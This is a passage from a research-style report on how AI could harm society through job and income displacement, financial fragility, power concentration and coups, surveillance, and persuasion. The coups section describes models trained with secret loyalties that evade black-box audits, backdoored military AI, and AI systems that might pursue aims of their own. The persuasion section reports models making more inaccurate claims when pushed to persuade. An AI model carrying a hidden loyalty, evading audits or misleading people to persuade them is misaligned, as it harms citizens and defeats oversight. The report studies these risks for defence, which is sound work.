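From then on, a worker's labor is worth only as much as the compute it saves. If the compute needed to replace a bookkeeper could otherwise produce $40,000 of output a year, no employer will pay the bookkeeper more than $40,000 a year. In Restrepo's model, comparative advantage always leaves humans with something worth doing, but it guarantees only that the wage is above zero. The same limit applies to supplementary work, since employers would automate it if it paid more than the value of the compute needed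 to replace it.

In the simplest version, where all work is bottleneck work, total output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate everything the workforce does, and A is the output from one unit of compute. The labour share, the fraction of total income that goes to workers, is H / (Q + H). If Q equals H, workers get half of all income. If Q is nine times H, they get 10%, and if it is 99 times H, they get 1%. Their wages are the same in all three cases, but total income grows with Q, so when Q is much larger than H, nearly all income goes to whoever owns the compute.

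Restrepo also concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy that already arranges production efficiently, moving them there can't raise total output, so their labor must be worth at least as much where they are.

That result is about the total, so translators could lose a great deal while electricians gain. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real AI-free zone would need land and electricity, and data centres could outbid it for both. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that even if it didn't, the total of wages and returns on land and other scarce resources would still rise. But workers who rent could still be worse off, because that total includes the income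 of landowners.

The harm also depends on how quickly automation happens. If compute is scarce, wages adjust gradually, because firms automate each task only when it becomes worth the cost. If compute is plentiful and the obstacle is know-how, firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how, so wages move in jumps. A skill may command a high premium for years because it is the last thing AI can't do, then lose that premium suddenly, and someone halfway through a three-year training course has no good way to prepare for the drop.

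Other models, with different assumptions, give milder results. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that physical tasks people find easy are often hard for machines. If people keep doing some of those tasks, labour's share of income can stay above zero however much compute grows. In *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025), wages fall if AI is a close substitute for workers, but workers can share widely in the gains if AI complements them. The disagreement is mostly about how capable and how cheap machines will become, which economic theory can't determine.

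### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence of displacement so far concerns early-career workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and splits them into five groups.

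From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The declines in employment are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, according to data on how people use Claude. Where people mostly use it to assist their own work, employment is flat or rising. Base pay has hardly changed. Two effects may be cancelling out, since pay can rise in an occupation when AI takes over the simple tasks and leaves the expert ones, and fall when it takes over the expert ones. Pay may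 also be slow to adjust, and the data leave out bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. They checked several rival explanations, mostly by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. The gap between these two groups for young workers is about 18 percentage points.

| Rival explanation | What happened when they allowed for it |
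|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | The gap barely changed |
| A slump in technology hiring | The gap persisted without technology firms or computer occupations |
| Remote work | The gap narrowed slightly, to about 15 points |
| Something affecting graduate jobs in general | The gap halved, to about 9 points |
| The end of a pandemic hiring boom | The gap was back to its 2018–2019 level by late 2022, then kept widening |

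Education is the most serious of these. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, so disrupted schooling during the pandemic could have hurt the same young people. But AI may be best at the written-down knowledge that universities teach. If so, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. With education, interest rates and remote work all taken into account, the estimate is about 8 points and no longer statistically significant.

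The ADP payroll sample also leans towards large firms and misses many new ones, which may be hiring some of the people that established firms are not. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in a large national survey, with a confidence interval that includes zero. This discrepancy is a better reason for doubt than interest rates are. Comparing the ADP data with the survey's later years would help to settle whether the whole country is following the same trend.

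Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three 2025 studies by other researchers that found little effect on overall employment. In their own sample, total employment grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. These findings are consistent with the fall in entry-level jobs, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Researchers disagree more about what caused that fall. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI, and Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT.

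The fall in entry-level hiring at these firms looks real, and AI plausibly caused part of it, though how much is still unclear. Even a modest effect could matter, since firms that train few beginners now may be short of experienced staff in ten years.

### Workers' share of US income

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. The share peaked at about 58% in 1970, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since 1929. Corporate profits reached a record 13.2%, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic.

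A second official measure, which covers only non-farm businesses, showed a labour share of 53.0%, the lowest since that series began in 1947 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics had earlier reported 52.8% for the second quarter, so it must have since revised that figure upwards.

Pay can rise even as workers' share of output falls. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year, while hourly compensation rose 1.0% after inflation. The productivity figures don't show an obvious AI boom. The 2.1% rise is close to the average of 2.2% since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. Third-quarter growth was higher, at an annualised 3.6%, but quarterly figures vary widely.

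The labour share had been falling for decades before that. Economists blame earlier technology, cheap imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of very profitable firms with few employees. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with less than a tenth of the staff. Part of the decline is due to accounting, because many partners in law firms and hedge funds now take their earnings as business profits.

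Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, argues that the recent productivity gains came largely from ordinary automation, tighter hiring and investment that preceded the AI boom. He thinks AI's main contribution so far has been to concentrate gains in fewer firms (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). The economist Loukas Karabarbounis thinks AI could already be lowering workers' share of income without reducing the number of jobs, for example if computer science graduates still find work but at lower salaries than they expected.

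The record low is therefore weak evidence that AI has hurt workers, but better evidence against assuming that they will automatically share in the gains. In the 1990s, productivity gains from cheaper software spread through the economy and wages followed. Today unions are weaker and profits are more concentrated, so this could take longer or not happen at all.

### When many firms rely on the same AI

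A financial crisis could do similar damage much faster. In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, warned that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing decisions more alike. It also warned about dependence on a few suppliers.

In a hypothetical example, 20 banks use AI to judge mortgages, and each model has a 5% chance of badly underestimating losses. If the models are independent, one bank will be wrong on average, and the chance that all 20 are wrong is practically zero. If all 20 banks buy the same model, the average is still one, but there is a 5% chance that they are all wrong at once. The other banks could probably absorb a single failure. But when 20 banks need cash at the same time, they all try to sell the same assets, prices collapse, and even careful lenders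 lose money on their holdings.

AI trading systems could cause a sudden market crash by reacting to the same news with the same orders, much as older algorithms did in the Flash Crash. An outage or cyberattack at one widely used AI supplier could also stop many firms from working on the same day.

In the 2008 financial crisis, many investors made the same mistake because they had trusted the same credit ratings on mortgage securities. This precedent doesn't help much in estimating how likely AI is to cause a similar crisis, which depends on how many firms let similar models make important decisions and how often people overrule them. Regulators have patchy data on both. A bank can't detect the danger by testing only its own model, because a new model could be more accurate than the old one at every bank and still make the financial system more fragile.

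### Counting gains against losses

Unlike a pandemic, which has almost no benefits, AI that puts clerks out of work also makes insurance cheaper, so an analyst has to decide whether to subtract the gains from the losses. Suppose 1,000 clerks each lose $10,000 a year, while a million customers each save $20. The losses total $10 million and the gains $20 million. Counting only the losses would make almost every useful invention look harmful, but reporting only the net benefit of $10 million would leave out the clerks, even though losing $10,000 can make someone lose their home and saving $20 changes very little.

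Restrepo's result on total wages has the same limitation. A fair comparison needs at least the net effect, the losses of those who lose most, and how long those losses last.

Money and deaths are harder still to compare, and income that changes hands should not be counted the same way as wealth that is destroyed. US gross domestic income is about $33 trillion a year, so a fall of one percentage point in the labour share moves about $330 billion a year from pay to other kinds of income. That amount is more than three times the $100 billion in damage that one expert survey used as an example of a catastrophe. If a regulator values preventing a death at $10 million, the same amount is equivalent to 33,000 deaths a year. A cyberattack that destroyed $330 billion of equipment would make the country poorer by that amount, but the transferred income still exists, and some of it reaches workers through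 their pension funds. The transfer is not harmless, however, because long-term unemployment and poverty damage people's health, and some of them die earlier.

Economic harm also leaves no event to investigate, unlike a cyberattack, which has a date and a victim who knows about it. If a graduate never gets an interview, neither the graduate nor a statistician looking at that one case can tell whether the reason was AI, interest rates or a weak application.

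### What can be done about it

Model safeguards such as filters and user vetting do little to prevent job displacement, because requests such as summarising an insurance claim are legitimate and the users are ordinary companies. Making the model more reliable might speed up displacement, because firms could then spend less on checking its work. If a single developer refused to automate office work, its customers would mostly switch to a competitor.

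Developers can design products that assist workers instead of replacing them, though customers may prefer replacement if it is cheaper. They can also publish data on how people use their models. The finding that job losses are concentrated where AI replaces tasks, for example, depended on data that Anthropic released.

Governments control most of the effective measures. Taxes affect whether firms automate. When a government taxes machinery lightly and wages heavily, a firm may replace a worker even if the machine is barely more productive. Competition policy can push firms to pass on savings through lower prices, and stronger unions can win some of the gains as wages. Unemployment insurance and retraining help people who lose their jobs, but retraining is risky if the next occupation may also disappear.

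If most income goes to the owners of compute, Restrepo suggests either paying everyone a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. Either policy could replace lost wages, but people would depend on the government to keep paying, and workers would not regain the ability to withhold their labour, a loss that also has political consequences.

Financial instability requires different tools. Regulators can require banks to hold more capital, run stress tests in which a widely used model fails everywhere at once, and make firms show that they could keep operating without their main AI supplier. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast. These measures work even if nobody predicts which model will be wrong, and several would also help in a crisis unrelated to AI.

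## Political power

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. The plotters ran the army, the police and the secret service, but they still needed the people under them to obey.

Every ruler needs soldiers to carry out orders, officials to keep records and issue permits, workers to keep the economy running, and taxpayers to pay for it all. Any of them can refuse, and a ruler who expects refusals has a reason to hold back. If AI systems could do their jobs, refusing would achieve much less. That could help someone seize power suddenly, and it could also slowly remove a government's reasons to look after its citizens.

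### How AI could help a coup

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three risk factors: AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow his or her orders, even illegal ones. Human officers can refuse an illegal order and may face trial if they obey it. An AI system has no such reason to refuse unless its developers build one in. China already requires a mild form of political loyalty from chatbots, though to the ruling party rather than to one person. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese rules require models to uphold "core socialist values", and that a 2025 standard tells developers to exclude any training data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal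 or "undesirable".

A hidden loyalty would be harder to oppose, because nobody would know about it. An executive, an engineer or a foreign spy could train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help them. If the army and several ministries then adopted that model, one act of sabotage would affect all of them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports an experiment in which auditors could question models of three sizes, each with a secret loyalty built in, but could not look inside them. The auditors missed most of the loyalties. They did better once they knew whom a model was meant to favour, but their detection rate stayed low. Checks of the training data reliably found the samples that had planted the loyalty. Such checks help only if the saboteur doesn't also control the data or the people checking it. The experiment shows that hidden loyalties are feasible,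 but there is no public evidence that any model in use has one.

Exclusive access to the most capable AI models would let a small group hack, plan or design weapons far better than anyone who might oppose it. Access is already unequal, since AI companies use new models before releasing them and reserve some versions for vetted organisations. The size of the advantage depends on how long the lead is and how fast models are improving. If the length of task that AI can manage doubles every 131 days, a group with a six-month lead can use AI for tasks about 2.6 times as long as its rivals can. If it doubles every 90 days, the same lead allows tasks about four times as long.

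A coup of this kind could also backfire on its leader. A commenter on the forum thread about *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to carry out the seizure and couldn't easily use people to keep those systems in check. If the systems had aims of their own, the plotters would have removed obstacles to those aims.

### States that no longer need their citizens

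The slower route does not require anyone to plot a takeover. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the position of those in charge. A government builds schools, roads and fair courts partly because educated, secure citizens earn more and pay more tax. If AI did most of the work, the government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would gain little from building schools. Citizens would also lose bargaining power. A general strike that would cost the government most of its revenue today would cost it very little if nine-tenths of that revenue came from data centres.

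*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar argument and adds that states rely on citizens to staff their security forces and legal systems. Automation could replace citizens in these roles and as taxpayers, perhaps without anyone having planned it.

Drago and Laine compare this future with states that depend on oil revenue. Such states can sell oil whether or not their citizens are educated, and many neglect their citizens. The comparison can be tested against decades of data on oil and politics.

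How people fare under a resource-rich autocrat can depend heavily on the ruler's choices. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had slightly more than $8,000 per person in annual resource income between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think rulers' spending depends on the threats they see to their own survival. If they are right, the analogy suggests a worse outcome with AI, because a ruler with automated police would have less to fear from a neglected population.

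The statistical evidence is strongest for countries that are already autocratic. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, finds that oil wealth makes authoritarian governments last longer. He cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies that found oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. But petroleum is the only resource that studies consistently link to less democracy. Results for existing democracies are mixed, and some studies find that oil makes them more stable.

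Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dispute this idea. They followed countries over long periods instead of comparing oil states with others at one time, and found no sign that growing dependence on resources undermined democracy. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed data going back to 1800 from a later version of that work and concluded that each side was partly right. They found no strong effect before the 1970s, but after 1980 countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. They attribute the change to governments nationalising the industry in the 1970s, because foreign companies had kept most of the profits until then.

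That finding suggests that the harm from AI depends on who collects the money. A government that owned its country's AI companies, or taxed them very heavily, would resemble an oil state after 1980. If the companies kept most of the profits, the government would still need its other taxpayers, but the companies would gain much more influence over it. A country with no AI industry might lose its wage-tax revenue without gaining any from AI.

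Drago and Laine suggest tracking where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. This measure is useful but is a poor warning sign by itself. Norway, which had strong institutions before it had oil, is a thriving democracy with a national fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Research that Drago and Laine cite found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

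The oil analogy gives good reason to expect AI revenue to help existing autocracies survive, but much weaker reason to expect it to bring down established democracies. The analogy may still understate the danger, because oil states need human soldiers and clerks, and the prospect of their oil running out gives them some reason to develop their people's skills. An AI-funded state might not need those workers or expect its revenue to run out.

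### Evidence on repression, armies and concentration

There is no known case of someone taking or keeping control of a state because AI had replaced the people who could have refused to help. The existing evidence covers only individual steps in this pathway.

The best data is on surveillance. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines facial recognition in China, using 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*. Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after local unrest. It is therefore hard to measure whether the technology works, because the places with the most facial recognition also have the most unrest.

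Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects the likelihood of unrest but which police cannot control. Where police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition (a measure of the typical spread between places), weather conditions that favor unrest had about a quarter less effect on it. The reduction was about half for facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by other local agencies. The estimates are imprecise, and the first is compatible with anything from almost no reduction to one of about half. The data come from news reports and predate the current generation of AI.

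Beraja and colleagues found that a year after buying AI, Chinese police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. AI had reduced the need for patrols but created work for people who could interpret its output. This finding bears directly on whether rulers can manage with fewer people, though the researchers don't conclude that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

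Language models have since extended surveillance from faces to words. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that state systems already use abilities any chatbot has, such as classifying text, picking out names and mapping who knows whom. Russia's Oculus system searches for banned material online and monitors the people who share it. Ryan and colleagues describe AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons, including pressure on courts to let AI recommend sentences. The Chinese state is also funding models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, which commercial models handle too poorly to monitor. Their report comes from an Australian think tank and was funded by the Human Rights Foundation, but much of it rests on documents that others can check. For example, they conclude from more than 100 job advertisements for censors that AI does much of the work but still depends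 on people for political and cultural judgement. Those people could in principle let banned material through, though there will probably be fewer of them each year.

Armies are automating too. In June 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, put most of the military's drones, along with its autonomy and swarming software, under one office, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs*. On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* links the move to the war in Ukraine, where drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties. Ukraine and Russia had already created their own drone forces (Mick Ryan, *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The US Army plans autonomous units in its armour, aviation and engineering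 branches, and wants to field autonomous combat vehicles by the 2028 financial year.

These programmes show that armies want machines to do more of the fighting. They are weak evidence that soldiers are losing the power to refuse orders, since people still have to launch, repair and supply drones. The programmes are also subject to ordinary political checks. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the command is still a proposal, with a target date of October 1, 2027. The president could create it without a new law but would have to notify Congress. The Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

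A more automated army would also give plotters a different target, the AI systems that control it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that someone could take over these systems through a backdoor, an insider's instructions or a cyberattack. A successful attacker would both gain the weapons and deprive the other side of them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through paid programming interfaces. The market is concentrated, but three rivals are much safer than one company would be. Market share is also an imperfect guide to who could seize power. A plotter might need to run millions of agents at once, so control of computing power would matter more, and a company's share of sales doesn't show its share of the chips.

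### Could rivals, courts or citizens stop it?

Competition between developers is probably the best protection at present. If the head of one company tried to seize power, the government could turn to other companies with models nearly as good. Competition offers less protection against a head of state, who may be able to give orders to every developer in the country.

Models with downloadable weights offer some protection even then, because nobody can switch them off remotely. They trail the leading closed models in cyber skills by only a few months. But a good model doesn't give its user an army or a data centre, so an opposition group running a few hundred copies would be badly outnumbered by a government running millions.

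Others trust courts, parliaments and elections. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone doesn't prove that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one must explain why the available means of correction would fail. They could fail because institutions also depend on people to carry out their decisions. A court can order a president to release a prisoner, but someone has to open the cell. If the prison runs on software that accepts commands only from the president, the ruling may have no effect. This explanation is convincing for a state that has automated most of its police, prisons and army. No state is close to that, so institutions can still resist and have time to set conditions on what governments automate.

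AI could also help citizens watch their governments. Researchers uncovered much of what is known about Chinese surveillance by reading large numbers of contracts and job advertisements, and AI makes such work far cheaper. A journalist could check every contract a ministry signs instead of a handful. However, a government can see its citizens' phone records and camera footage, while citizens see only what the government publishes or someone leaks. Exposure also achieves little unless voters, judges or officials can act on it. Such monitoring will therefore help most in countries that are still fairly free.

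### The trouble with central control

Measures against biological and cyber misuse often restrict who can use the strongest models. Taken far enough, these restrictions would give one company or government agency the exclusive access that someone planning to seize power would want.

Suppose that each organisation with an unrestricted model has a 2% chance per year of someone there abusing it, independently of the others. With 20 such organisations, the yearly chance of abuse in at least one of them is about 33%. A single abuser is enough to cause an engineered pandemic, so having fewer organisations is much safer against that threat. But if someone at one of the 20 tried to seize power, the other 19 could use their own models to resist. If only one organisation had such a model, nobody else would have a comparable one.

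*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe. Restricting access to prevent misuse can concentrate power, but this conflict is less severe if the restrictions are narrow. A filter on dangerous virology does little to help a would-be dictator, as long as many people can still use the same model for everything else. It is harder to decide whether to restrict general skill at hacking or military planning, because attackers, would-be dictators and the people who would have to stop them all want it.

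Where some central control is unavoidable, its design matters. Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several bodies that can check one another. A government could, for example, buy military AI from more than one developer and give parliament's auditors a model as capable as the one the army uses. A model could leak from any additional body with access, so sharing access would reduce protection against misuse to some extent.

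## Persuasion, false information and reliance on AI

Voters, judges and officials can resist an abuse of power only if they find out about it. AI could damage how people come to know things (the "epistemic" pathway) in three ways. Propagandists can use it to persuade people of whatever suits them. Easily made fakes can become so common that people stop believing genuine evidence. And people who leave their thinking to AI may lose the skill or habit of judging for themselves, or drift towards the same opinions because they all consult the same few models.

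Reliance on AI can harm people even if the chatbot they use is perfectly accurate, because they could become less able to think without it. Researchers know the most about persuasion, which they have tested on tens of thousands of people.

### Experiments on persuasion

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). It covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Each model was instructed to persuade participants to take one side of an issue. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the experiment, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the AI's side than a control group. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

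The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with checkable claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Both results count against the common fear that AI will win people over by exploiting what it knows about them.

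Methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. Telling one model to make things up increased its false claims without making it significantly more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly.

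Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in Britain about political issues, and opinions about candidates may be harder to move. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in three countries around national elections, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans talked to an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the conversations moved support by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of that remained a month later. The effect was larger in Canada, where people who had talked to an AI backing Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him, compared with about 3 points for Harris in the US. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before, which may explain the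 difference.

Two or three points is still a large effect for an election campaign, since Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. In all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every model to stick to the facts.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered a top prize of £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and raised about three times as much money for charity as they did.

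The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The advantage might therefore be smaller in speech, because a machine that talks much faster than a person is hard to follow. Participants were also bad at noticing when they were being misled. Their sense of whether their partner had made things up had almost no relationship to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

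Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation with a chatbot therefore seems to do little lasting damage. Weekly conversations might do more, but nobody has tested this.

Persuading people to act differs from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a study of 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A campaign might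 gain more from using AI to mobilise its sympathisers than to argue with its opponents, though signing a petition takes much less effort than voting or protesting.

### Correcting false beliefs

The same ability can weaken false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to their specific reasons over three rounds of messages. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later.

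This effect was more durable than any found in the political experiments, possibly because people who looked into the matter afterwards found that the AI had been right. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite later work in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. Whoever writes the AI's instructions decides whether it corrects false beliefs or spreads them. Correction also requires believers to talk to an AI that disagrees with them, which these participants were paid to do.

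### Why propaganda struggles to find an audience

Real influence campaigns look very little like these experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russian one worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It ran a fake research centre that hired local people, who apparently did not know who employed them. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published seemed to be these employees' own work. The operators used AI to forge leaked documents, but mostly to write reports to their bosses.

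The operators' biggest success came from impersonation rather than eloquence. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. A Polish news report about the event then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's admirers from entry.

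OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, which grades campaigns from 1 to 6 by how far they spread. It was the first operation at that level that the company had disrupted, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. The operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports are a poor measure of their influence.

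The Iranian operation comes close to a natural experiment because the same operators used ChatGPT both to polish articles by seven invented journalists and to write batches of social media comments. Around a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 of the articles, and one of those outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The comments got hardly any likes or replies. The difference was that the articles ran in outlets whose editors had already built an audience.

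Publishing more articles doesn't guarantee an audience. *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams* (Shivam, 2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Few real people engaged with them. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps propagandists with volume and translation, but not with getting their material in front of people in a credible way.

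A hypothetical campaign shows why reach matters so much. Suppose a million people see an invitation to discuss immigration with a chatbot, 1% accept, and a fifth of those stay for the whole conversation. If the chatbot changes the minds of one in ten of those 2,000 people, the campaign wins 200, and perhaps 30 of them would still agree several months later if the effect fades as it did for the debaters' AI rival. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would raise the initial total to 400, while getting 10% of people to accept the invitation would raise it to 2,000.

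One way around this bottleneck is to influence the chatbots people already use. Vinci's *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation* describes Portal Kombat, a Russia-backed network that published 3.6 million stories in 2024, apparently so that AI models would pick them up. Researchers at NewsGuard, which tracks disinformation, found that chatbots regularly repeated the network's claims. Their tests don't show how often ordinary users ask questions that would bring up those claims.

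The other way to reach people is to control a chatbot they already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week, so a company that slanted its model's answers, or a government that could order it to, would not need fake newspapers. That possibility makes the persuasion experiments more relevant to the political pathway than to foreign propaganda.

The evidence on campaigns is biased because AI companies can report only the operations they catch on their own services. A skilled propagandist could run a model with downloadable weights and never appear in these reports. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of a small model of this kind from about 6 points to 9, matching a far larger commercial model, by having a second AI pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. The second AI was a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system cost more to run than the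 small model alone. Even with a better model, a propagandist would still need to find an audience.

### When people stop believing real evidence

Fakes find an audience easily when people are already looking for news. After US and Israeli strikes on Iran began in late February 2026, AI-generated videos of missiles hitting an American aircraft carrier spread on TikTok. *Tehran Times* published a satellite image of a damaged US radar base, but the BBC found that it was an altered version of a real image of another place. The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* cites the social media analysis company Cyabra, which counted more than 145 million views of Iranian-linked disinformation in under two weeks. View counts don't measure how many people saw the material or believed it, and many of the accounts that spread it were fake.

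Large numbers of fakes can do damage even if nobody believes them. If 5 in 100 war videos are fake and viewers can't tell which, viewers who trust every video will be right 95% of the time. If 60 in 100 are fake, they will be right more often if they disbelieve every video, including the 40 real ones, so genuine footage of a massacre would no longer convince them.

Guilty people benefit from this doubt, and researchers call that benefit the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation kept more support when the evidence was a written report, but the tactic mostly failed against video. The false denials didn't lower people's general trust in the media. The researchers ran the experiments before convincing AI video became cheap, so false denials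 may now work better against video.

### Reliance, flattery and lost skill

The clearest evidence on reliance comes from schools. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested AI help with maths practice on nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam that nobody could use AI for. Another group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of full answers. They did even better on the practice problems than the first group, and about as well in the exam as the students who had practised without AI.

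So the harm depended on the product's design, which is encouraging. The study also measured how well teenagers learned something new, whereas an experienced accountant who hands routine sums to AI may lose much less. Showing that adults lose skills they already have would take years of comparing people who use AI heavily with similar people who don't.

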